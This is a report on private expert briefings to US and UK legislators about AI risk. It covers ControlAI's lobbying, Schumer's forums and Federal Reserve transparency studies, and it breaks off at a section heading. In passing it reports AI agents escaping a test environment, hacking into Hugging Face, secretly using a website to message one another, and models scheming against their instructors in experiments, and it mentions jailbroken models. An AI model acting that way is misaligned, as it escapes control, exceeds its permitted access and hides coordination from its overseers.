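# Private expert briefings to legislators on AI risk, and the track record of such advice

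## What a private expert briefing is and why legislators depend on them

A private expert briefing is a meeting in which experts inform legislators or their staff without the public present and usually without a published transcript. The experts may be scientists, company executives, government officials or campaigners. Legislators in the United States and the United Kingdom learn much of what they know about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) in such meetings. Participants and researchers disagree about whether the meetings serve lawmaking well. Briefings on AI are too recent to have a long track record, so much of the evidence comes from older ways of advising legislators on technology.

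### Forms of briefing

The simplest private briefing is an office meeting, where one or two visitors sit down with a legislator, sometimes with an aide present. In late July 2026, Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, were due to meet Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. Days earlier, an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, had broken out of its test environment, according to *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat* (Stanciuc, 2026). In such a meeting, a legislator may hear about an accident from the head of the company that caused it, with nobody present to give another account.

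Staff briefings are given to aides, who matter because they pass on what they hear. In *Is a new job in Rep. Moran’s office a sign*, Irwin (2026) explained that technical knowledge in the US Congress tends to start with committee staff, who prepare briefings for the committee's members. Each member's personal staff then interpret the material and fit it to the member's priorities. An expert's claim may therefore pass through two groups of staff before it reaches a legislator.

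Members-only sessions bring many legislators together to hear invited speakers. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, planned one for senators of both parties on what he called the "extraordinary dangers" of AI, as Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop*. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, dated it to 16 September and listed three speakers: Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field; Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk; and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated a break-in by AI agents at the AI platform Hugging Face. Sanders already had a position, having announced a bill to ban the most powerful future AI systems only days before.

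A classified briefing contains secret government information and is open only to people authorized to hear it. US legislators may attend because of their office, but their aides need a security clearance, so a senator may have to listen without the aide who normally handles the subject. That same September, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer asked for a classified briefing for all senators. He wanted senior officials to explain how the government was testing powerful AI models, restricting technology transfers to China and preparing for cyberattacks that use AI, according to *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026), a local news report.

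The last form of briefing accompanies a commissioned study. A legislature or agency asks a group of experts to investigate a question, the group writes a report, and some of its members present the findings in person to legislators or committee staff. The listeners can compare what they are told with the report, which others can also read if it is public.

### Hearings, reports and lobbying

A hearing is a formal committee session where witnesses testify, normally in public and on the record. On 30 September 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who now leads a small research non-profit, spoke to a Senate subcommittee for five minutes. *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) links to a recording and to the full written testimony on the Senate's website, so anyone who disagrees with the testimony can quote it and say why. After a private briefing, outsiders have only what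 the participants choose to repeat.

Published reports are also open to that kind of challenge, and a single institution may both publish advice and give it privately. According to the Institute for Government's *What support are MPs given to do their jobs?*, the House of Commons Library publishes public research briefings and also answers confidential inquiries from individual members of Parliament (MPs).

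Lobbying is harder to separate from briefing, because the difference lies in the purpose. A briefer aims to inform the legislator, while a lobbyist aims to obtain a decision, such as a vote or a signature, and one visit can do both. Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, García Martínez, a policy adviser at the campaign group ControlAI, briefed more than 70 UK parliamentarians from several parties. About a third were MPs, and the rest were from the House of Lords and the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Her account, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describes 45-minute meetings in which she explained that developers do not write an AI model line by line as they write ordinary software. She also showed members the list of scientists and company heads who had signed a 2023 statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, and took basic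 questions. She then made what she called "a clear ask" for the member to publicly support ControlAI's campaign for targeted regulation of the most advanced AI systems.

One in three of the members ControlAI met agreed to its request. Each meeting combined a briefing (the explanation) with lobbying (the request), though a member's diary would list it as a single appointment. ControlAI had no comparison group of members who heard only the explanation, or nothing at all, so its figure cannot show which part of the meeting persuaded members to agree.

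### Why legislators rely on outsiders

Legislators have small staffs for the range of subjects they must vote on. *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023* (Petersen, 2023) and *Senate Staff Levels, 1977-2022* (Petersen and Wolanin, 2023) provide the standard counts for Congress. Both use the chambers' telephone directories, which may miss some people and count others twice. The Institute for Government gives the UK total.

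| Chamber | Year of count | Staff in members' own offices | Average per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| US House of Representatives | 2023 | 6,680 | 15, of whom about 8 in Washington |
| US Senate | 2022 | 4,162 | 42, of whom about 25 in Washington |
| UK House of Commons | 2023 | 3,672 | between 5 and 6 |

These totals overstate the capacity for policy work, since many of the staff answer constituents, handle the press or manage the diary. UK offices have especially few staff. A written parliamentary answer in March 2026 confirmed that the core staffing budget still assumes a "notional" office of five full-time staff (Nichols, 2026, *Independent Parliamentary Standards Authority*). According to the Institute for Government's figures, about 100 of MPs' staff leave their jobs each month, or roughly a third of the workforce in a year. Members of the House of Lords often have less help than MPs,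 and García Martínez met some who had no dedicated staff.

Congress has traditionally kept its deeper expertise in committees, but House committee staff fell from 2,233 in 1992 to 1,170 in 2023. Most of that drop came in a single year, from 1,947 in 1994 to 1,258 in 1995, after a new Republican majority under Speaker Newt Gingrich carried out a promise to cut committee staff by a third. There was no lasting decline in the Senate, where committees had 1,084 staff in 1977 and 1,194 in 2022.

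A well-staffed committee still depends on outsiders, but it can check their accounts against one another, which no short meeting allows. Lenhart (2026), in *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About*, recalled the House antitrust subcommittee's investigation of Apple, Amazon, Google and Facebook in 2019 and 2020. Over 16 months its staff gathered nearly 1.3 million documents, took submissions from 60 antitrust experts and interviewed more than 240 people. Lenhart is a former congressional aide who wants Congress to hire more staff, and she picked a case that shows them at their best. Still, an office with one overstretched aide could not attempt an investigation like this.

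Congressional offices are short of time as well as staff. In October 2026 Irwin found that apparently no member of the House directly employed anyone to work only on AI. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, was about to hire the first such person, a fellow. In every other office, he told her, AI is "one of multiple things that that staffer has to handle". In a 2023 survey of senior congressional staff by the Congressional Management Foundation, a non-profit that advises congressional offices, 81% said that the demands of the job overwhelmed them. Only 138 of some 2,700 people replied, so the unhappy may have been over-represented. *State of the Congress 2024*, which reported the results, also found that the share of staff "very satisfied" with access to non-partisan expertise inside Congress had risen by 20 percentage points in a year (Goldschmidt, 2024).

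Few legislators have the training to fill this gap themselves. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Membership of the 119th Congress* (2025), the 541 members of the Congress that sits until January 2027 include ten engineers, two physicists, two chemists and five former software company executives, while 187 members hold law degrees. A physics degree alone would not equip anyone to judge a claim about an AI model, and lawyers can learn, but most members have to choose whom to trust before they can reach a view on such a claim. Senators can try only some of the technology for themselves, because their offices may use chatbots but not the more advanced tools at the centre of the safety debate, as McDaniel (2026) reported in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off*.

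Both legislatures have in-house technical help. The Congressional Research Service acts as shared non-partisan staff for Congress, the Government Accountability Office audits federal programmes and assesses technologies, and the UK has its Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology. These offices serve every member on every subject. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center list Congress's other sources of technical help as the executive branch, universities, think tanks, non-profits, industry associations, lobbyists and the National Academies. Most of these want something from Congress, even if it is only the next grant or contract.

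### The risks that briefings cover

Briefings on AI risk mostly concern frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that may follow them. The easiest danger to explain is misuse, in which a person deliberately uses AI to do harm, for example to break into computer networks or help make a weapon.

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Legislators heard about small-scale warnings of it in 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its agents had hacked into Hugging Face. In September, it emerged that other OpenAI agents had earlier taken over a German website and used it as a message board for one another, and that company officials had known for weeks without disclosing it. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) describes both incidents.

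Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo described it to senators as systems "better than the best humans at everything, while also being faster and cheaper". He told them that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic plan to build it by automating AI research, and guessed there was about a 50% chance of this automation by the end of 2028. A briefer can document misuse and agents that escape their tests, but nobody has built superintelligence, so a briefer has to forecast it from trends and theory, and legislators have no existing case to compare with the forecast.

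### The competing views and how to test them

Much of the longer track record comes from three advisory bodies. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 as its own staff of technology analysts and closed it in 1995. JASON is a group of independent scientists, most of them academics, who have studied technical problems for the US government since 1960, often in secret. The National Academies are private societies of distinguished scientists, engineers and physicians that appoint committees to advise the government, mainly through published reports.

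Defenders of private briefings say that legislators and experts speak more frankly when nobody is recording. Critics say that private access favours whoever can afford to seek it. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, an article from a group that scrutinises corporate influence on government, points out that six of the largest technology companies together employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress. Some of these critics, along with Lenhart, conclude that legislatures need advisers on their own payroll. Others would trust outside scientists if they were organised under rules on who takes part and who reviews the work. Sceptics doubt that a lack of information is what holds up legislation. They can point to September 2026, when warnings were plentiful but Congress still had no consensus, as Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of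 consensus in Congress*.

Each of these views depends on claims about what briefings do in practice. Four questions test those claims, and they need separate answers because legislators can be persuaded by wrong advice or ignore advice that is accurate.

1. Did the advice change what legislators thought or did? Thanks at the end of a meeting count for little, since parliamentarians are, as García Martínez noted, "typically polite and non-confrontational". A vote or a cosponsorship, which is a legislator's public act of adding their name to a bill, counts for more. The best evidence compares legislators who received a briefing with similar ones who did not.
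2. Was the advice accurate? Answering this takes a record of what the experts said and enough time for events to confirm or refute it. Private briefings often lack the record.
3. Was the advice independent and open to checking? This turns on who paid the experts, who chose them, whether they had a conflict of interest (a financial, professional or ideological stake that could bias them), and how much of their reasoning an outsider can read.
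4. Did better law follow? This is the hardest to establish, because legislators act for many reasons at once and disagree about what counts as better. The useful cases are those in which someone can trace a provision back to a piece of advice and then look at how the provision worked.

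## The private briefings legislators have had on AI risk since 2023

In May and June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release, an AI safety advocate held between 50 and 70 meetings about AI risk with congressional staff. The advocate mentioned loss of control and superintelligence without dwelling on them, as part of a longer list of risks that included deliberate misuse and the pressure on developers to race one another. Many staffers asked whether there was a draft bill they could look at. Partway through the meetings, the advocate began bringing a one-page summary of regulatory ideas.

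The advocate estimated that the meetings mostly led staff to think more about AI risk and rank it higher among their offices' AI priorities. Staff seemed curious and had few fixed opinions. Another person with Washington policy experience doubted this impression, saying that offices hire many staffers for their skill at seeming to listen. The advocate's estimate is modest, but it still relies on how staff behaved in the meetings.

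Senators received their first classified briefing on AI on 11 July 2023, according to The Hill's *Senators grapple with response to AI after first classified briefing*. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, and others had warned that members needed expertise on the industry. The speakers included Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence; Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defence; and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office. About 70 of the 100 senators attended, and Schumer called the session a "candid, wake up call", as reported in Defense Daily's *Classified AI Briefing to Senators A ‘Candid, Wake Up Call,’ Schumer Says*. What the officials said remains secret, except that they discussed AI's risks and opportunities. The Hill reported that senators came out more worried but with no clear plan for legislation.

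### The AI Insight Forums

In September 2023 Schumer began a longer series of closed meetings, the AI Insight Forums. He held nine by the end of the year, with speakers from industry, civil rights groups, trade unions and universities.

The first forum, on 13 September, brought Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg to the Senate. Fortune (2023) reported that Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, thought it wrong to take advice on regulation from "the biggest monopolists in the world". The Democrat Elizabeth Warren also criticised the event. The day before the forum, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had proposed licensing requirements and a new federal agency to oversee AI, and on the day of the forum Hawley introduced a bill against deceptive AI-generated content in political advertisements. Hawley objected to the idea of the briefing, so the timing of these proposals is weak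 evidence that it prompted them.

The second forum, on 24 October, was about innovation. Schumer invited 23 experts, among them Max Tegmark, the physicist who would speak at Bernie Sanders's session three years later. Tegmark's non-profit, the Future of Life Institute, had organised an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. He welcomed the forum's bipartisan spirit but said that Congress was moving too slowly on threats to human existence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Organizer of AI ‘pause’ letter warns Congress is not moving fast enough*. Tegmark's submission, *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark* (2023), is on Schumer's Senate website, but the senators' questions and his answers are not public.

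Before the seventh forum, Todd Young, an Indiana Republican who was working with Schumer on AI, said he was "frankly a little surprised" by how little senators disagreed. Fortune (2023) reported in a review of the series that he had expected more argument over the role of government and the protection of workers. Agreement is easier when nobody has to vote on a text, and the forum that dealt most directly with catastrophic risk had not yet taken place.

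That forum, held on 6 December 2023, covered risk and alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). The speakers included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two senior computer scientists who warn of catastrophe; Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic; and Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who considers such warnings overblown. Senators heard opposing expert views in one sitting, unlike in an office visit from a single group.

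In May 2024 Schumer, Young, the Republican Mike Rounds and the Democrat Martin Heinrich published a policy roadmap. It set out ideas for Senate committees to consider and had no legal force. In *FLI Statement on Senate AI Roadmap* (2024), Tegmark welcomed the senators' recognition of the risks from artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most mental work). He called the roadmap a step towards "tangible legislation". More than two years later, senators were still negotiating an AI safety bill.

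### ControlAI's campaign in four countries

ControlAI, a campaign group that mixed briefing with lobbying in its early UK meetings, has published more about its private meetings than most organisations that hold them. The figures show how many people it met and how many agreed to its request, but nearly all of them come from ControlAI itself, and nobody outside the group has checked them.

The group started in the UK in September 2024 without contacts in Parliament. García Martínez first approached members who had shown an interest in AI, but this was slow, so she began writing to members more widely. She followed up with those who did not reply and ended meetings by asking for an introduction to a colleague. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2026), she counted 140 first briefings up to February 2026. She spoke to a parliamentarian directly in 126 of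 them and only to staff in the other 14, whereas the advocate who toured Congress in 2023 had mostly reached aides. MPs made up 42% of the sample, members of the House of Lords 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22%.

The 45-minute meetings relied heavily on the 2023 extinction statement. García Martínez explained that if she simply asserted that AI could cause human extinction, a parliamentarian would ask how, and a policy adviser from a campaign group had little authority to answer. If she showed the signatures, the claim came from Nobel laureates and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. She would point out Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and let the member read down the page. This approach depends on members accepting the signatories' judgement before they have heard the reasons for it.

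Some parliamentarians suspected that the company heads were exaggerating how powerful their products were in order to attract investors. García Martínez replied that Hinton had left Google to speak freely, and that some company employees had been willing to forfeit millions of dollars in shares to issue warnings. After the statement, she cited experiments by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which AI models schemed against the people instructing them. She also compared AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must demonstrate safety before the public uses them. For members who wanted to know whether voters cared, she cited a YouGov poll commissioned by ControlAI, in which 87% of the British public supported making developers prove that their systems are safe before release.

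García Martínez estimated informally, from her conversations, that 80 to 85% of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, and that few had done more than use a chatbot for simple tasks such as help with a speech. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" A parliamentarian assured her that if a company were building something unacceptably dangerous, its board would stop it. Several members and aides also said that technology firms often lobbied them about the benefits of AI, and that hearing from a visitor about the risks was a change from this.

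The briefings ended with a request to support a public statement. The statement repeats the 2023 warning about extinction, contrasts useful specialised AI with superintelligent systems that "would compromise national and global security", and calls on the UK government to deliver the binding regulation it has promised for the most powerful systems. ControlAI showed a draft to some MPs and staff, who predicted that no politician would sign anything containing the word "extinction". García Martínez reported that more than 100 parliamentarians had signed it by February 2026.

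ControlAI wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence, but the statement does not mention a prohibition. García Martínez wrote that the group raised that demand in later conversations, once members understood the subject better. Those who signed therefore endorsed regulation in general terms, and may or may not favour a ban.

The share of briefed members who agreed to sign also rose, from one in three in May 2025 to about one in two by January 2026, according to Andrea (2026), who summarised ControlAI's results partly to attract donors. The briefings may have become more persuasive with practice, but the rise does not show this by itself, because other things changed too. García Martínez recalled that the first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win because each took a political risk alone. After 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began to introduce colleagues, more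 constituents wrote to their MPs through ControlAI's email tool, and members saw people they trusted on the list. She also credited outside events, including the spread of sexualised deepfakes.

Some supporters may never have had a briefing. In March 2026 Andrea put the number of lawmakers briefed at 279, and at least 100 of these appear to have been in Canada and Germany, which leaves fewer than 180 for the UK. If half of those had signed, there would be fewer than 90 UK supporters, but the group counted more than 110. Either more than 60% of the UK lawmakers briefed signed, or a good number of people signed without a meeting. The second explanation fits García Martínez's description of interest passing from one parliamentarian to another.

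ControlAI's counts for its four countries use different units:

| Country | What ControlAI counted | Figure | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Lawmakers supporting its statement | More than 110 | January 2026 | Andrea |
| US | Congressional offices briefed | More than 90 | March 2026 | Andrea |
| Canada and Germany together | Lawmakers briefed | More than 100, up from about 50 two months before | March 2026 | Andrea |

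The web page *ControlAI's Work in the US* gives an undated count of more than 100 members of Congress and staff briefed since mid-2025. Because the count combines members and staff, it could include many offices where only staff attended. ControlAI tells Americans directly that the world should prohibit superintelligence, which is a blunter message than the statement in Britain.

In December 2025 UK MPs used debates and newspaper articles to call for a prohibition, and in January 2026 members of the House of Lords raised superintelligence in two debates, one of them on an international moratorium. By March a supporter had tabled a cybersecurity bill amendment that described superintelligent AI as a threat to national security. In Canada, ControlAI staff, Tegmark and others spoke at a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk. Andrea wrote that the group's work "led to" the debates and the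 hearings. The group was plainly involved, since it knew many of the speakers, but AI was in the news throughout, and some of these members might have spoken up anyway.

### Companies, scientists and Congress in 2026

In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic gave separate classified briefings on the same day to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee. Both companies had new models that were unusually good at computer security work. Anthropic had held back its model, Mythos Preview, from public release because it could quickly find and exploit serious software flaws, while OpenAI had decided to release GPT-5.4-Cyber in stages to different groups of users. Little is public about the content of the briefings beyond what a committee aide told Axios for *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. The aide said the companies discussed what such models mean for the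 security of critical infrastructure and touched on a White House memo that accused China of copying American models on an industrial scale.

Briefings like these two were routine. OpenAI told Axios that it had briefed several House and Senate committees that week, as well as the White House, and Anthropic said that it regularly briefs congressional staff on what its models can do. The committee's chairman, the Republican Andrew Garbarino, had also been holding private roundtables with technology executives. He was discussing that work with Jay Obernolte, a fellow Republican who introduced a bill for a federal AI framework around the same time. The roundtables may have influenced the bill, but the timing does not prove that they did.

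Members of the same committee also attended a briefing that month on jailbroken models, meaning models manipulated into ignoring their safety rules. They saw how such a model could help someone carry out a school shooting or a bombing. August Pfluger, a Republican from Texas, told reporters afterwards that what he had seen was "very scary" and that AI needed guardrails. Andy Ogles, a Republican from Tennessee, said that Congress was "light years behind". Reactions like these are rare in the public record of private briefings. They also came minutes after a vivid demonstration, so they are weak evidence of how the two men would vote months later.

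Sanders first presented his own experts in public. On 29 April he livestreamed a roughly 75-minute panel from the Capitol with Tegmark, the Canadian researcher David Krueger and two scientists in China (Broadband Breakfast, *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists*, 2026).

Sanders's session on 16 September was private. In the months before it, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and people inside the AI companies had begun to issue warnings. Sanders's letter of invitation pointed senators to a post by Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Curi reported that Coxon had just left Anthropic because he thought neither company took the dangers seriously, and that he suggested a pause in development. Sanders scheduled the session from 4 to 5 p.m. The three announced speakers were Hinton and Tegmark, both well known for urging caution, and Cotra, who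 had investigated the break-in. None of them represented an AI company.

There appears to be no public list of the senators who came. The fullest reaction on record is from Tegmark, one of the speakers. Three days later he said that lawmakers were taking the risks more seriously, and he called for an "FDA for AI", a regulator modelled on the US agency that approves medicines (Cirrone, 2026, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*). His account is firsthand, but he has campaigned for such measures for years and had every reason to describe the meeting as a success.

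One week after the session, Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic member of the House, unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence and create a federal agency for advanced AI, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The briefing cannot have produced the idea, because the two men had already announced the bill on 3 September in a press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The bill as announced included the permanent ban, a pause on advanced development until a regulator had written safety rules, and an instruction to seek international agreements.

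Schumer requested a classified briefing for all senators two days before Sanders's session. He first asked how the government judged severe risks under a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, and what safeguards it had put in place. The White House had completed the framework in August but had not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Schumer also asked how officials were keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and how they would defend hospitals, water systems, power grids and elections against attacks that use AI. His statement gave no date and named no officials, as *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* noted, and it is unclear whether the briefing took place. Schumer had led the Senate majority in 2023, when a president of his own party sent the officials, but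 in 2026 he led the minority and was seeking answers from a Republican administration.

Senators of both parties were also working on an AI safety bill that month. On 10 September they seemed close enough to introduce it within a week (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). By 29 September the talks had stalled, and it was uncertain whether a bill would appear before the November elections (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Sanders's session fell between those two dates, but the timing alone doesn't show whether it helped the talks, hurt them or made no difference.

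On the day news of the stalled talks broke, Mark Warner, who had been due to meet the heads of OpenAI and Nvidia in July, asked the Senate to pass a bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that any senator can block. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set binding standards. Developers of frontier models would have had to give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, objected that the bill gave the board and the department too much authority and that Congress should not legislate on AI "hastily or in a closed manner". He said he was working on a different bill with senators from both parties. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs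 feted at White House* (2026) describes the exchange.

The Democrats who spoke for Warner's bill relied on public facts. Andy Kim cited safety incidents that the companies had recently disclosed, and Brian Schatz doubted that companies preparing to go public would restrain themselves. Private briefings may have shaped how these senators understood the incidents, but they could have made the same arguments from newspaper reports alone.

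Also on 29 September, Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, attended a lunch at the White House with President Trump and the heads of several technology companies, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Afterwards Johnson praised the industry's statement of principles and promised only that Congress would "continue to assess", Roll Call reported. He already opposed quick regulation, so his remarks do not show that the executives changed his mind. Later that day the White House released a commitment, signed by Trump and the executives, that made each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and left open whether its steps should later become law.

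The testing framework that Schumer had asked about was still secret a week later. On 6 October, two Democratic senators wrote to administration officials to ask how much the industry had influenced it, according to *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

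## The case for closed doors, and who can check what was said

Chuck Schumer closed the AI Insight Forums to the press and the public, and senators of both parties defended him. The case for private briefings depends on four claims about what people will do when no outsider is listening.

One argument for closed doors is that legislators will admit what they do not know. Mike Rounds, who hosted the forums with Schumer, said the organisers wanted to avoid "grandstanding" and let lawmakers feel "comfortable" asking about an unfamiliar subject, according to NBC News Clone's *Senators voice skepticism about Schumer's AI summit*, an unofficial copy of an NBC News story. In Britain, García Martínez found that parliamentarians and their aides welcomed a setting where they could ask "silly questions". Her meetings also brought out mistaken beliefs that members might never have aired in a debate,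 such as some people's assumption that an AI system must be conscious or evil to scheme. Members were less open about disagreement, because they tended to be polite even in private.

Experts are supposed to share doubts and unfinished ideas more freely in private. Alan Greenspan made this argument to a House committee in 1993, when he chaired the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. He said its policymakers needed to try out "half-thought-through, but nonetheless potentially valuable, notions", and feared that publicity would leave only "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) quote his warning and test it in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*.

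Privacy may also let rivals talk to one another instead of to the cameras. Schumer wanted experts "talking to one another and answering questions" while senators "just listen", according to VentureBeat's *Senate begins private AI meetings*. After the first forum he told reporters that the participants had been "unvarnished", and that all of them had raised a hand when he asked whether government should help regulate AI, according to the transcript in Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*. The show of hands is weak evidence of frankness, because one of the participants, Sam Altman of OpenAI, had asked senators for regulation at a public hearing four months earlier.

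Finally, people can discuss secret or commercially sensitive facts in a closed meeting. A company that describes an unrepaired software flaw in public helps attackers as well as legislators. This claim needs little testing, but it justifies closing only the part of a meeting that deals with those facts. Some debates need no secrets at all, as a National Academies committee concluded about encryption policy in 1996.

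### When an audience makes experts conform

It is harder to settle whether privacy makes experts more candid. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, modeled the problem mathematically. In the model, an employer relies on an expert, and neither knows whether the expert is competent. The expert receives a private clue about the state of the world, chooses what to do, and wants only to be thought competent. Prat compared an employer who sees both the expert's choice and its result with one who sees only the result.

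Prat's example is abstract, but it fits an AI briefing. Suppose a new model is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and half of all experts are able. Able experts always recognise a dangerous model but can only guess about a safe one. The rest guess every time. If they all reported honestly, 60% of the reports of danger would come from able experts, compared with a third of the reports of safety.

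An expert whose report is visible then has a reason to say "dangerous" whatever the clue. If the model turns out to be dangerous, the employer's estimate of the chance that the expert is able rises from one half to two thirds if the expert said "dangerous", while an expert who said "safe" is exposed as a guesser. If the model turns out to be safe, the estimate stays at one half whatever the expert said. Every expert therefore says "dangerous", the employer learns nothing, and the advice is right half the time. When the employer sees only whether the advice worked, the expert does best by following the clue, and is right five times in eight. If able experts were instead better at recognising safe models, every expert whose report is visible would say "safe".

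Publicity does this damage only when one answer is much better evidence of ability than the other. In other cases experts report honestly, and an employer who can see their advice can more easily tell good experts from bad ones.

A private briefing matches the model only in part, because the legislator hears all of the advice. Closed doors hide the advice from others whose opinions may matter to the expert, such as colleagues, investors and the press. An expert who worries about them may speak more freely in private, but one who wants to impress the legislator and be invited back still has the same reason to conform.

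Prat also showed that experts resist conforming when they fear being proved wrong, so publishing advice does more harm when it is harder to see how the advice turns out. By this reasoning, forecasts of superintelligence are poor candidates for immediate publication because events may not settle them for years. Claims about what an existing model can do are better candidates because a test might settle them within weeks.

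Fox and Van Weelden showed in *Costly transparency* that judging experts by results can leave the employer worse off when one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other. The expert may back the most likely outcome when the employer needs caution. An adviser who predicts each year that AI will cause no catastrophe could build an excellent record and still be dangerous to rely on.

### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

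The best real-world test of Greenspan's fear comes from his own committee, the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates. Its meetings include up to seven Washington-based governors and the presidents of the 12 regional Federal Reserve banks. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were later erased. In October 1993, amid pressure from Congress, most members learned that typed transcripts still existed. The Fed soon agreed to publish them with a five-year delay, and later extended the policy to future meetings. Researchers could therefore compare what the same people said when they expected secrecy with what they said when they expected publication.

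Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, found that members of the Federal Open Market Committee voiced less disagreement with Chairman Greenspan once they knew that outsiders would read their words. They studied what members said in 72 meetings between 1989 and 1997, because formal votes would have hidden much of the change. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, had found that members voted against the chairman's proposal only 7.5% of the time but disagreed with it in about 30% of discussions of the short-term interest rate.

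Hansen and colleagues followed the 19 members serving in late 1993 for four years before and four years after the change. They separated the part of each meeting in which members presented prepared views of the economy from the part in which they responded to Greenspan's policy proposal. Because the economy and the style of debate were changing too, they compared newcomers, who had reputations to make, with colleagues who had about 20 more years of experience at the Fed.

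| What members said | Average change, economic discussion | Average change, policy discussion | Newcomers compared with veterans, policy discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | up 10% (weak evidence) | up 30% | no clear difference |
| Separate statements | no clear change | down 16% | down 34% |
| Questions | no clear change | down 29% | down 52% |
| Numbers mentioned | up 53% | up 45% | up 78% |

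Greenspan was partly right. Policy discussions became more scripted, with longer speeches and fewer questions, and newcomers withdrew the most. The averages may exaggerate the change, because after 1993 staff began to edit the transcripts lightly and may have removed short interjections. Comparing newcomers with veterans largely avoids that problem. The comparison also suggests that newcomers became less willing to disagree with Greenspan, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance on Meade and Stasavage's own measure of dissent.

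Newcomers also came better prepared, citing more data and raising a wider range of topics in the economic discussion than veterans did. To weigh this gain against the lost dissent, Hansen and colleagues measured how much the topics a member raised at one meeting reappeared in what others said at the next. Newcomers' influence rose by 1% to 12% across all versions of the measure, and their influence on Greenspan in particular also rose. The researchers concluded that preparation mattered at least as much as conformity, but did not claim that interest-rate decisions improved.

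Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, did try to measure the quality of the advice, using records from 1970 to 2008 and a statistical model of which recommendation suited the state of the economy. They estimated that openness improved recommendations in recessions and worsened them in booms, with a gain overall. Members dissented less, but they also held back their own policy biases to look competent and impartial. The estimate depends heavily on the model's assumptions. If it is right, publicity has a benefit that Greenspan left out, and that benefit would matter more for company executives and campaigners, who have stronger biases to hold back than central bankers do.

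Some of the missing disagreement may have moved to private talks before meetings. Calomiris, an economist critical of the Fed's governance, counted 208 dissenting votes by governors between 1957 and 2013, only four of them after 1993 (Calomiris 2020). The regional presidents, who work outside Washington, cast the other 72 dissents in those later years. Calomiris argued that members negotiate embarrassing disagreements away before the meeting, and Greenspan is known to have visited governors one by one beforehand. Hansen and colleagues found stronger effects when they left the governors out of their analysis, so these visits probably do not explain their results.

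Like AI briefers, central bankers are specialists with reputations to protect, and Hansen and colleagues thought the Fed's committee worked "rather like an advisory committee" to Greenspan. But its members also vote, meet eight times a year, draw a public salary and face colleagues who know the subject as well as they do. An AI briefer may appear once, work for a company with billions at stake and face nobody able to spot a mistake. The questioners at the Fed were also mostly trained economists, so the fall in questions there is only weak evidence of how a senator who knows little about AI would behave on camera.

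The evidence supports privacy for free discussion, where people ask questions and change their minds. It gives little reason to keep prepared presentations secret, because openness led to better evidence in that part of the Fed's meetings.

### Errors that nobody outside can correct

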